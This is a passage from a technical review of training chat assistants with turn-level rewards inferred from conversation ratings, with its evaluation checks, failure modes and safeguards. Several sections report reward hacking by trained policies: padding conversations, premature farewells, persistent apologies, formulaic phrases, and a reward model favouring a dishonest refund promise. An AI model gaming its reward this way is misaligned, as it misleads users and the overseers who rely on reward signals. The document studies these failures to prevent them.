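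Vanwinckelen then compared 14 learning algorithms on image, text and other datasets with known instance labels. Algorithms that did better on bags tended to do better on instances, but the correlation was fairly weak, and many algorithms ranked differently on the two. With a measure that depends only on how a model orders the examples, the two rankings often nearly matched on one group of datasets, but not on the images or texts. *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* (2016), the journal version of this work, concludes that researchers should use whichever measure fits their purpose. Most of the papers Vanwinckelen reviewed measured accuracy on bags, probably because few datasets have instance labels.

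The same mismatch appears in work on maths solutions. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of training a network to score reasoning steps. They measured how well each network found the first error in a solution and how often it picked a correct solution from up to 64 candidates.

| Method | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking a correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 40.2 | 55.2 |
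| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

Jia and colleagues' method ranks first at both finding errors and picking solutions, but the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.14. MathShepherd and SCAN are the two worst at finding errors but rank second and third at picking solutions. Both score a step by how often solutions continued from it succeed, rather than by whether the step is correct. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method lags behind networks trained on human labels for each step.

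### Synthetic tests with planted rewards

We can also check the method without human judges. We choose a rule that assigns a reward to every turn, such as 4 points for each correct answer and minus 1 for each needless question. We then compute each conversation's score from these rewards, train the method on the scores alone, and compare the rewards it infers with the ones the rule assigned. Only the scores need to be artificial, so the conversations can be real.

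Such tests can separate methods that predict scores about equally well, as the key task of Early and colleagues did. On another of their tasks, in which an agent lands a spacecraft and then takes off to hover, the model that predicted episode scores most accurately had about 13 times as much error in its step rewards as a model that added up its rewards. The researchers also wrote a few episodes by hand to examine the model's memory. In one, the agent kept charging a battery after it was full, and they checked that the memory tracked the charge.

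A planted test is more revealing if it includes a decoy. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built tests around a shortcut that works in the training data but fails in the test data. In their first test, a bag is positive if it contains a certain kind of instance, and every negative training bag contains a conspicuous decoy. In the test data, the decoy appears in the positive bags instead. For conversations, the decoy might be the phrase "Have a nice day!", added to every good conversation in the training data and every bad one in the test data. A model that had learned to penalise mistakes would be unaffected, but one that had learned to treat a missing farewell as a bad sign would score good conversations as bad and bad ones as good.

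In the second and third tests, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance, as when a user needs both the clarifying question and the right answer. The second test keeps the decoy. In the third, a model can take a different shortcut by counting relevant instances without checking that both kinds are present. The table shows how often each model ranked a positive test bag above a negative one, with 0.50 equal to chance.

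| Model | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based pooling | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Highest instance value | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Bag's label copied to every instance | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| CausalMIL, built for the standard assumption | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On the first test, the first two models ranked the training bags perfectly but ranked every pair of test bags in the wrong order. A company that checked only how well they fitted the training scores would have seen no problem.

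Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Raff and Holt warn against treating a pass as proof that a model is correct, because the method that copies labels passes the first test while ignoring the assumption behind it. Failures also need careful interpretation in conversations, where something missing can be a real fault. If the assistant never asked for the ticket type, a model that lowers its score for the missing question is right. Planted scores also do not show whether real users judge conversations by the planted rule. It is best to test several planted rules, including one in which the worst turn decides the score and one in which hard requests lower it whatever the assistant does.

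### Deliberately altered turns

Deliberately altering a turn tests the reward model on text whose quality is known. For example, an evaluator can take 100 conversations in which the assistant answered correctly, then write one version of each answer with a factual mistake and one that paraphrases it. The reward should drop for the mistake and barely change for the paraphrase. If the two changes are about equal, the reward model is responding to wording. This comparison also matters for one-response training, because both versions answer the same conversation history.

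The conversation should stop at the altered turn, so that the user's original thanks can't earn the wrong answer a high reward.

A reward that doesn't drop for a mistake may still reflect users' ratings accurately. Someone who is confidently told the wrong refund rule may give the conversation a 9 and discover the error a week later. In that case the reward model has learned what users reward, and the problem is using their ratings as the goal. Comparing rewards on altered turns isn't enough to tell this apart from a model that divides the conversation's score badly among its turns.

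To settle that, the company needs ratings of real conversations in which it varied the response at random. Suppose the assistant asks a clarifying question in a random half of 2,000 conversations that open with a vague request, and answers at once in the other half. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.11, so an improvement of half a point from asking would be clear. Given that result, the reward model passes if it also scores asking higher than answering in these conversations. For rewards based on prefix values, the average difference should also be about half a point. These conversations must stay out of the model's training data. Each experiment tests only one kind of choice, so this check suits a few common decisions, not every turn.

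### What published dialogue methods have checked

Most methods for dialogue have had some check on single turns, but few of the checks are demanding. *Predictive Engagement*, *What is wrong with you?* and SOTOPIA-RL compared turn values with human judgements, but they appear to have pooled turns from different conversations, so their correlations may partly reflect which conversations went well. SOTOPIA-RL's comparison also covered only GPT-4o's labels, not the reward model that was trained to imitate them and from which the policy learned. Lee and colleagues compared GELI's rewards only with listeners' smiles, Feng and colleagues had experts compare SAVOIR's credits with SOTOPIA-RL's, and DEUS could check turn scores only for simulated users. None of these methods appears to have been scored on finding the worst turn in a conversation, although researchers on maths reasoning now routinely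 score methods on finding the first wrong step.

### Datasets with both kinds of label

A public test needs conversations rated both as a whole and turn by turn. Chu and colleagues released search conversations with both kinds of rating, from the users themselves and from outside annotators. These conversations are unusually suitable because a researcher can infer turn rewards from a user's conversation ratings and compare them with the same user's turn ratings. However, they have only about three responses each, which limits how well they can test the ranking of responses within a conversation.

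InterMT is much larger, with 15,604 opening questions and 32,459 human annotations that cover four aspects of each turn and five of the whole conversation. About 42% of its 52,600 dialogue instances have five or more turns. Chen and colleagues used language models with image tools to write the questions and answers, and kept two to four responses to most questions. People compared responses at each turn, so researchers can use the dataset to test whether an inferred reward ranks alternative responses to the same history as people did.

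Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict human preferences at one level and tested them at the other. Models trained on preferences between whole conversations predicted preferences between turns better than the reverse. This is encouraging for redistribution, but it could also happen if some responses were better throughout, in which case the model wouldn't need to locate the turns that mattered. The researchers found that directly modelling turn-level preferences captured people's judgements better.

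The labels in InterMT have two weaknesses as a check on inferred turn rewards. They come from crowd workers who read the conversations, so no score reflects the experience of someone who needed the answer. The workers also rated the turns before the whole conversation, which may have made the two sets of ratings agree more. Chu and colleagues suspected the same effect in their users' ratings.

Language models can't yet replace human judges. Chen and colleagues had several advanced models rate material that people had also rated. The models' ratings matched the human ratings about 60% of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations.

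Other recent datasets focus on the whole conversation. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) introduces 600 everyday conversations between students and chatbots, each two to ten turns long. Five researchers rated every conversation overall and on ten aspects of quality. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) uses 200 voice conversations in which callers booked or changed flights with one of four AI systems or a human agent. Raters compared the conversations in pairs on whether the agent completed the task and how human it sounded. Every flight request went to all five agents, so the difficulty of the request doesn't distort the comparison. Adding turn judgements to these conversations would take modest effort, since the recordings total less than 18 hours.

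## How errors in turn rewards reach the trained policy

A reward model can pass every check on recorded conversations and still harm the policy, because training changes which responses the policy writes. If the policy that produced the recordings rarely wrote a response, an error in that response's reward has little effect on the checks. But if the error raises the reward, the trained policy will write that response far more often.

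The solution of the usual training objective, given earlier for a single history, shows how much more often. If the reward model rates one kind of response δ points too high compared with the alternatives, training multiplies the odds of that response by an extra factor of

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the policy says goodbye in 1% of its responses to a certain kind of conversation history, and the reward model rates goodbyes one point too high. The error raises that share to 1.6% if the penalty weight β is 2, and to 36% if β is 0.25.

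### Extra turns that raise the return

Suppose the reward model gives 3 to each of the three responses in the ticket conversation, which fits the user's score of 9. If the policy adds three more responses that also earn 3, such as offers of further help, the return doubles to 18. The user's rating stays at 9, or falls if the extra messages annoy her. Many padded conversations in the archive would have corrected the reward model, since users can't give a score above 10, but the old policy rarely padded.

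This happens only in whole-conversation training, because one-response training ignores the rewards of later turns. Averaging the rewards creates the opposite incentive. If three responses earn 2, 7 and 0, their mean is 3, and a policy that stops after the second response raises it to 4.5.

Experiments with other kinds of agent have produced both effects. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about long videos. When its developers gave it a reward of 0.2 for every turn, the average number of turns rose to more than three, and then the agent began giving random answers and failing the task. Making the reward conditional did not prevent the collapse. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward model graded each step of a written solution. When the average step grade made up 40% of the reward, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the researchers divided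 the rewards by the number of steps, it wrote the whole solution as one step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a third failure, in which the policy earned high rewards for meaningless steps with nothing after them, because the reward model scored each step without using the steps that followed. A turn reward model has the same limitation when it scores a promising reply in a conversation that then makes no progress.

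Single responses can also grow longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that trained policies sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Training does not always have this effect. Before the turn-level training in *EIBench*, the model's replies grew from 78 characters at the first turn to 161 at the eighth. By step 180 of training, they started at 103, peaked at 122 on the third turn and fell back to 109, so longer replies do not explain the model's gains.

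### Phrases that accompany good conversations

Copying a conversation's label to each of its turns overrates farewells, and a reward model that makes little use of earlier turns keeps this error. The policy can then get a high reward by writing the reply that usually follows a thank-you, such as "You're welcome, I'm glad that's sorted", before the user has thanked it or the problem is solved.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* measured this effect in chat models trained to earn heart reactions, which users often leave at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and to 2.8% with stronger training. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and in some conversations the more strongly trained model said "bye" at every turn. The confounding affected the policy even though each heart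 is attached to a single message. A single rating for the whole conversation gives the reward model even less information to separate the farewell from what came before it.

The same problem can arise with cues other than farewells. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy then apologised persistently, and training collapsed. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small language model as the judge and found that the trained model wrote long monologues, repeated recent turns word for word, reaffirmed details for no reason and asked needless clarifying questions. So the reward for a clarifying question can be too high as well as too low.

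Some of these habits look harmless in any one reply. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model learned from psychologists' preferences between replies. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. When they trained a story-writing model on a different reward model, almost all of its stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

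### Splits that are right only in total

One-response training can go wrong even when the turn rewards add up exactly to every score, as it did with the question about the ticket type. Suppose another user wants a refund that the company will probably refuse. The assistant can promise the refund, which leads to a disappointed user and a score of 4, or say honestly that a refund is unlikely, which leads to a score of 6. The reward model gives the promise 7 and the later turns −3, and it gives the honest answer 5 and the later turns 1. These rewards add up to the correct scores, but the promise gets a higher reward than the honest answer.

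Assume that the old policy chooses each option half the time, that β is 2 and that later responses don't change. One-response training compares 7 with 5, so the policy promises the refund 73% of the time and the average score falls from 5 to 4.5. Whole-conversation training compares 4 with 6, and the average score rises from 5 to 5.5.

*ICPO* (2026) gives some evidence that training on single answers discourages useful preliminary turns. In simulated conversations about maths problems, models trained with rewards for correct answers tended to reply confidently to incomplete questions instead of asking for the missing information. These rewards gave no credit for asking, which is a more extreme case than a reward that undervalues it.

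### Rewards that barely differ

The usual training algorithms rescale rewards, so a reward model that gives nearly the same number to every response can still change the policy substantially. The original form of GRPO divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a step that Baldo and colleagues left out. With the division, four responses with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 get credits of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, the same credits they would get with rewards of 5, 6, 4 and 5.

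The rescaling does no harm if the small differences are right. But suppose one response is truly better than another by 0.02 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The better response then gets the higher reward only 56% of the time, and the policy takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction the other 44%. This is probably part of why decomposition alone made Lee and colleagues' chatbots worse.

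### Conversations unlike the archive

A reward model learns from the old policy's conversations. Each response from the new policy becomes part of the history for its later responses, so unfamiliar text accumulates. If each response has a 10% chance of being unlike anything in the training data, 65% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one such response, and the reward model scores every later response in those conversations with unfamiliar text in the history.

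The penalty for moving away from the reference model accumulates in the same way. The user reacts identically to identical text, so the divergence over a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences of the assistant's responses. An average of 0.5 per response, over ten responses, makes 5 for the conversation. For comparison, picking the best of *n* samples has a divergence of about

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

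which reaches 5 when *n* is about 400. A modest change to each response can therefore add up to as much divergence as having the old policy hold 400 complete conversations and keeping the one with the highest reward. The comparison is rough, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence than best-of-*n* selection for the same improvement.

A reward model can also be wrong about text unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the error appears only when the policy writes answers longer than any in the data. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels reduces the problem. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds as the retrained reward models came closer to the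 true reward.

### A bound on the loss

If the inferred turn rewards are nearly right on every response, whole-conversation training can't go badly wrong. Let *r* be a set of true turn rewards that sum to the score, and let $\hat r$ be the inferred rewards. Suppose *r* and $\hat r$ differ by at most *e* on any response, and no conversation has more than *T* responses.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) writes the value of a policy as a sum over everything that can happen:

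$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy reaches history *s* and writes response *a*. These numbers add up to at most *T*, so replacing *r* with $\hat r$ changes the value of any policy by at most *Te*. Let $\hat J$ be the value under the inferred rewards, $\pi^*$ the policy that is truly best, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that is best under the inferred rewards. Then

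$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\le\,Te}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\le\,Te}\;\le\;2Te$$

The middle term can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest value under the inferred rewards. The argument still holds if we subtract the same divergence penalty from both values.

With ten turns and errors of at most 0.1 per turn, the policy loses at most 2 points, and it can lose that much. Suppose useful replies are worth 0.7 each and chatty ones 0.5, but the reward model underrates useful replies by 0.1 and overrates chatty ones by 0.1. Both then get a reward of 0.6, so training doesn't favor the useful replies, and a policy that always gives chatty ones loses 0.2 per turn, or 2 points over ten turns.

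One-response training needs a different condition, since it doesn't maximise the return. Suppose each reward is within *e* of the response's causal effect, meaning the change in expected score compared with the old policy's usual response. Every history has at least one response with an effect of zero or more, so the response with the highest reward has an effect of at least −2*e*. Over *T* turns, these effects add up to the difference between the new policy's expected score and the old one's, so the new policy is at most 2*Te* worse. In the refund example, the promise had an effect of −1 and the honest answer +1, but the promise's reward was two points higher.

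### Why the bound gives little comfort

The bound depends on the largest error over all responses the policy might write, but a test on held-out conversations measures the average error on responses the old policy wrote. A reward model can be off by 0.05 on average in the test and by 3 on a kind of reply that never appears there. The policy can also increase *T* by padding the conversation, unless conversation length is capped.

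Training also tends to reinforce responses that the reward model overrates. If 16 candidate responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring one is overrated by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 candidates, the average is about 3.2.

If the errors were only noise of this kind, more training would be inefficient but harmless. Gao and colleagues show that when true quality and error are independent and normal, a fixed share of every gain in reward is real:

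$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of each gain in the learned reward is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising. Quality falls only if the errors follow some other pattern, such as growing as the policy moves away from the training data.

Correcting a reward model's known errors can still leave other large errors for a policy to exploit. Baldo and colleagues collected the habits their counselling policy had used to exploit the reward model, built about 15,000 new training pairs that penalised them, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original. A new policy exploited it too, mostly through different habits. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*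 reports that adding a reward for appropriate length introduced other exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and reports that a correction for length did not solve the problem there either and may have made it worse.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means training against a learned reward until the true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it by replacing human judges with a reward model of six billion parameters. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, trained policies on those, and then scored the policies with the large model. The true score first rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the divergence from the original policy, these formulas fitted the results:

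$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight. With best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this formula on up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its predictions on up to 60,000.

More data and larger reward models raised the peak true score. The divergence penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. Runs with different penalties had the same true score at the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

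Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K*, the gain in true quality is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true quality and *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds $\log(pM)$, further optimisation brings no guaranteed gain and risks a loss. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only 2.3. If the same law held for whole conversations, ten times as many ratings would allow each response in a ten-turn conversation an extra divergence of 0.23.

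They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*. The experiments used single prompts and selected among the original model's responses without training a policy, so they provide no direct evidence about drift in long conversations.

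The closest evidence for conversations comes from Baldo and colleagues' counselling chatbot. In single-reply training, its score on MindEval, a benchmark of multi-turn mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the training reward kept rising. The largest drop was in the score for natural, non-formulaic replies, which fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 near the end.

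They then trained on conversations with a simulated patient, in which the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward was the average over the replies, so padding couldn't raise it. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward rose, even though the reward model could see the policy's earlier replies. The policy exploited some of the same habits, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The benchmark's judge is a language model, but the policy also scored lower at the end than at its peak when two other language models judged it. A reward model built from conversation scores would have the same weaknesses, plus any errors in how it splits those scores across turns.

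### Spreading credit evenly over an agent's turns

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (September 2026) tested what happens when training concentrates credit on the turns that seem to matter. Its agents handled retail customer service tasks that end in a database change, such as exchanging an item. For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of attempts and trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on it. One copy learned from a pass-or-fail result for each attempt. The others learned from a graded result, the share of the required database changes that the attempt made, and differed from each other only in how credit was divided among the turns. The table shows the average share of the required database changes that each copy got right on new tasks.

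| Credit given to the turns | Share of changes correct |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass-or-fail result, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Graded result, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Graded result, credit only on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Graded result, credit on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

Putting the credit on turns that made progress did no better than putting it on random turns, and both did worse than spreading it evenly across turns. The researchers attribute this to coverage. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came at one turn, when the agent wrote to the database. But success took five to eight tool calls, because the agent must look up the customer, the order and the replacement item before writing. Those lookups got no credit, just as the clarifying question gets none when the refund rule receives the whole 9.

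The even version gave every turn the full credit, so it also produced a larger total. To separate the effect of spreading the credit from the effect of the larger total, the researchers ran another test on an eight-billion-parameter model with 20 seeds. With the total fixed, putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over every turn. Putting it on about three turns lowered the rate by 1.7 points, and spreading it over every tool call removed the difference. Dividing a fixed total evenly, instead of giving each turn the full credit, lowered the success rate by a further 3.3 points.

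These results cover only the first update to the policy, so they don't show whether concentrated credit would catch up in a long training run. Retesting the same trained models shifted their scores by up to 0.16, so the researchers compared versions only within the same test batch. The way credit was shared made no difference with a four-billion-parameter model, which rarely completed the chain of lookups.

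Open conversations differ from these tasks in ways that could favour either approach. In the tasks, a program checked the final database, so the outcome was accurate, whereas a user's rating is noisy and partly reflects how difficult the request was. Nearly every lookup in the tasks was necessary, but a chat may contain several turns that made no difference and one mistake that decided the rating. In the study's artificial 12-turn task, concentrating credit on three turns worked better when no more than three turns mattered. A conversation that failed because of one wrong refund rule may resemble that case, provided the method can find the right turn. In another version of the task, concentrating credit worked better only when the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary turns separately, and a user who gives one rating at the end verifies almost none of them.

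### Where finer credit helped

Several studies described earlier found the opposite. Turn-level rewards beat a single final reward in EIBench, in the search agents of Tao and colleagues, and in the negotiating chatbots of Yu and colleagues. These results conflict less with *Coverage, Not Targeting* than they seem to, because those methods added information. A simulator supplied the user's mood after each reply, progress in each search was measured against a known answer, and GPT-4o read the whole conversation before assigning credit. *Coverage, Not Targeting* redistributed one final result using a progress signal that registered nothing on most turns. The paper predicts that learned turn rewards will help when they give credit to the necessary steps that such a signal misses.

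*Kevin* (2025), a system that writes and repeatedly revises programs for graphics processors, is another favourable case. Every version can be run and timed, so each turn has its own measurement. Each turn's reward also reflects the results of later turns, so a version that makes a faster one possible gets part of the credit. Kevin's developers chose these rewards because rewarding only the best version would have meant discarding every turn after it. Conversation ratings do not measure individual turns. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed for steps whose correctness is hard to check.

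Most of the successful methods, including EIBench and that of Tao and colleagues, also kept the final outcome in the reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tested how much it matters to tie step rewards to the final result when training models to solve reasoning problems. With two of the step-scoring reward models it tested, the reward rose quickly while the policy's text became repetitive and its accuracy fell. With a third, which tied each step's reward closely to the final result, training remained stable. For a chat model, the final result of a newly generated conversation is usually also a prediction, because no user has rated it.

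If turn rewards improve the policy, that doesn't show that they identify the right turns, since they also change the size and variety of the updates. *Coverage, Not Targeting* therefore recommends a control that gives the same amounts of credit to randomly chosen turns. If the policy improves just as much with this control, the method's choice of turns contributed nothing.

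## Setting up the training run to limit the damage

A company can seldom make inferred turn rewards accurate, but it can limit how much their errors change the policy. It can cap the rewards, combine them with the conversation score, and stop training when real users no longer benefit.

### Centring, capping and normalising

*EIBench* subtracts each conversation's average turn reward from the reward for each turn. This *centring* also keeps extra turns from raising the total. In the run without centring, the average reward began to fall shortly after it became positive. By then, many conversations had a positive average turn reward, and training added that average to the credit of every turn, good or bad.

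Centring also discards the conversation's average reward. Rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.07, 0.07 and −0.13, so training discourages the last reply even though it helped the user. If all the replies are equally bad, their centred rewards are zero, and only the conversation score can penalise them.

*Capping* limits the largest possible error. If every reward lies between −*c* and *c*, two responses can differ by at most 2*c*, so the solution of the usual training objective changes the odds between them by a factor of at most

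$$e^{2c/\beta}$$

With *c* = 1 and β = 2, the factor is at most about 2.7, however wrong the reward model is. With β = 0.5, it can reach about 55. A cap also hides real differences between good and excellent responses. It is reasonable to set the cap near the highest and lowest rewards in the recorded conversations, so that it mainly affects responses unlike the recorded ones.

*EIBench* also limits how much GRPO's rescaling inflates tiny reward differences, by never dividing by a standard deviation below 0.1. A reward that differs from the group average by 0.01 then gets a credit of at most 0.1, instead of the 1.41 in the earlier example. Without this floor, the trained model's average score was 14.4 instead of 22.4.

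### Controlling length

The simplest protection against padding is a maximum number of turns, which *EIBench* sets at eight. This limit suits simulated conversations, but real requests vary in how many turns they need.

A penalty for each turn is more flexible and harder to set. In the padded ticket conversation, every needless offer of help earned a reward of 3. A penalty of 1 still leaves each offer with a net reward of 2. A penalty of 3 cancels that reward, but it also gives a clarifying question worth 2 a net reward of −1. Centred or telescoping rewards avoid this problem because padding doesn't raise their total. They don't stop single replies from growing longer, so the company still needs to watch the word count.

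### Mixing turn rewards with the conversation score

The company can keep the conversation score in the training signal and let turn rewards adjust it. If $A^{\text{conv}}$ is the GRPO credit from the final score, which is the same for every turn, and $A^{\text{turn}}_t$ is the credit from the reward of turn *t*, the mixture is

$$A_t=(1-w)\,A^{\text{conv}}+w\,A^{\text{turn}}_t$$

With *w* = 0, every turn is credited with the conversation score, so training is noisy but unaffected by errors in how that score is split among turns. With *w* = 1, training uses only the turn rewards, so any errors in them become part of the objective.

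Suppose a conversation went badly and has a credit of −1, but a clarifying question in it has a turn credit of +1.5. The question's total is −0.5 at *w* = 0.2 and +0.25 at *w* = 0.5, changing sign at *w* = 0.4. A company would want a weight above 0.4 here if it trusts its turn rewards and below 0.4 if it doubts them.

Each new conversation the policy writes needs a score. Real ratings are best, but few companies can collect them for every training conversation. A program can sometimes check the result instead, for example whether the refund went through. Otherwise, a model must predict the rating from the whole transcript. That prediction can also be wrong, but it avoids the errors that come from splitting the score across turns.

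Published weights don't transfer between systems because the credits have different scales. *EIBench* multiplies its turn credits by 15 because they are around 0.01, while its outcome credits are around 1. Its results improved as the multiplier rose to between 10 and 15 and worsened at 20. Tao and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for the outcome and 0.2 for the turn credit, and also found that too much turn credit hurt results. Comparing the average size of the two parts after weighting is more useful than comparing the weights themselves. In the next-user-turn study by Zhao and colleagues, discussed below, turn credit made up about 36% of the total for the smaller model and 34% for the larger one.

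### Letting the outcome gate the turn rewards

Instead of adding the two signals, a company can multiply them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAMTRL*, did this with small models that answer questions about documents too long to read at once. At each turn the model reads one chunk and rewrites its notes, and at the end it answers from the notes. To score a turn, the researchers gave the same model only the relevant passages of the chunk and calculated the average probability it assigned to the notes it had actually written. They rescaled these scores to between 0 and 1. With $q_t$ for the rescaled score and *R* equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the turn reward is

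$$r_t=q_t\,R$$

The table shows the average accuracy over seven tests, in percent.

| Reward | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 37.3 | 40.2 |
| Turn score multiplied by outcome | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Turn score added to outcome | 19.2 | 38.0 |

Multiplying the two rewards beat rewarding the final answer alone by two to three points. Adding them did much worse, probably in part because it rewards plausible notes even when the answer is wrong. But Wang and colleagues added them with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't show that multiplying beats a well-tuned mixture. Accuracy fell to about zero when they didn't rescale the turn scores. It fell to 37.6% and 38.4% when they summed the probabilities over the notes, which favours long notes, instead of averaging them.

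With a gate, no turn in a conversation gets a reward if the user is dissatisfied. This protects against high turn rewards in failed conversations, but it also means that a useful question in a failed conversation gets no reward. A gate also passes the noise in a user's rating to every turn, so it suits outcomes that someone can check. The turn scores must not be negative, because otherwise a harmful reply would be penalised in a successful conversation but get 0 in a failed one.

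### Turn rewards as potential-based shaping

If the company has a real score for each new conversation, it can reward each earlier turn with the change in prefix value and the last turn with the real score minus the prefix value before it, as RUDDER does. In the ticket conversation, the prefix value is 9 before the sign-off, so the sign-off gets 0 if the user's score is 9 and −5 if it is 4. A wrong prefix value therefore moves credit between turns but doesn't change the training objective.

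In whole-conversation training, each turn's credit is the sum of its own and all later rewards. This sum equals $R-V_{t-1}$, the real score minus the score the reward model predicted before the turn. Shaping then does little more than reduce noise, but it also can't teach the policy a wrong goal. One-response training lacks this protection because it leaves out the correction at the end of the conversation.

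*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how normalisation can undo the protection of using small, telescoping rewards. The main experiments trained models to complete household tasks in a text simulation, with a reward of 10 for success. Each model also predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy. These rewards telescope, so they could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. But all eleven runs that kept them under GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In the household simulation, the models learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

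The failure began in groups where every attempt failed. The main reward was the same for all of them, so dividing by the standard deviation inflated the small differences in prediction reward to full size. Reducing that reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, and success ended at 0% or 1% in each case. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of training without the prediction reward. Wang also notes that the shaping theorem didn't apply, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions. The paper is a single-author preprint about agents, but the algebra also holds for conversations.

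Groups with identical outcomes are common. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 39% of groups with the smaller model and 31% with the larger one. It is safer to normalise the conversation scores by themselves, then add the weighted turn credits without dividing again.

*MICA* shows that difference rewards can work under a different normalisation. It measures how far a simulated user is from feeling fully supported and rewards each reply for reducing that distance. It adds each turn's reward to all later ones and compares the sum with those at the same turn number in other conversations, because these sums vary with position. It then mixes the result with the normalised reward for that reply alone. Over three training runs, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 84.2 on a test of emotional support, compared with 73.6 for ordinary GRPO and 68.9 before training.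 The test uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do with real users.

### The drift penalty and refitting

The company can choose the penalty weight β from the size of the reward model's errors. If the reward model typically misjudges the difference between two responses by δ, and the company accepts that such an error may double the odds of the wrong response, it needs

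$$\beta\ge\frac{\delta}{\log 2}$$

For an error of half a point, β must be at least 0.72. This penalty also limits real improvements, because the odds of a response that is truly one point better rise only fourfold. To estimate δ, human judges can compare several responses to the same history. If a stronger penalty only has the same effect as stopping early, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, saving many checkpoints from one run takes less compute than repeating the run with different penalties.

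A penalty or a cap doesn't give the reward model any data on the policy's new behavior. To get that data, the company has to release the updated policy to some of its users and collect their ratings, then refit the reward model. If the company has 100,000 conversations a day, sends 5% of them to the new policy, and gets ratings on one in ten of those, it collects 500 new ratings a day.

Refitting also updates the value of responses whose consequences have changed, such as asking for the ticket type once the assistant learns to state the refund rule correctly.

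The old conversations should stay in the training data, because they contain bad responses that the new policy no longer writes but could return to. The reward model should stay fixed between refits, so that the objective doesn't change while the policy is learning. The company should also keep some of the new ratings out of the refit for monitoring.

### Placebo runs

A *placebo run* repeats the training with turn rewards that can't contain the information they are supposed to. *Coverage, Not Targeting* recommends one kind, a control that assigns credit to randomly chosen turns.

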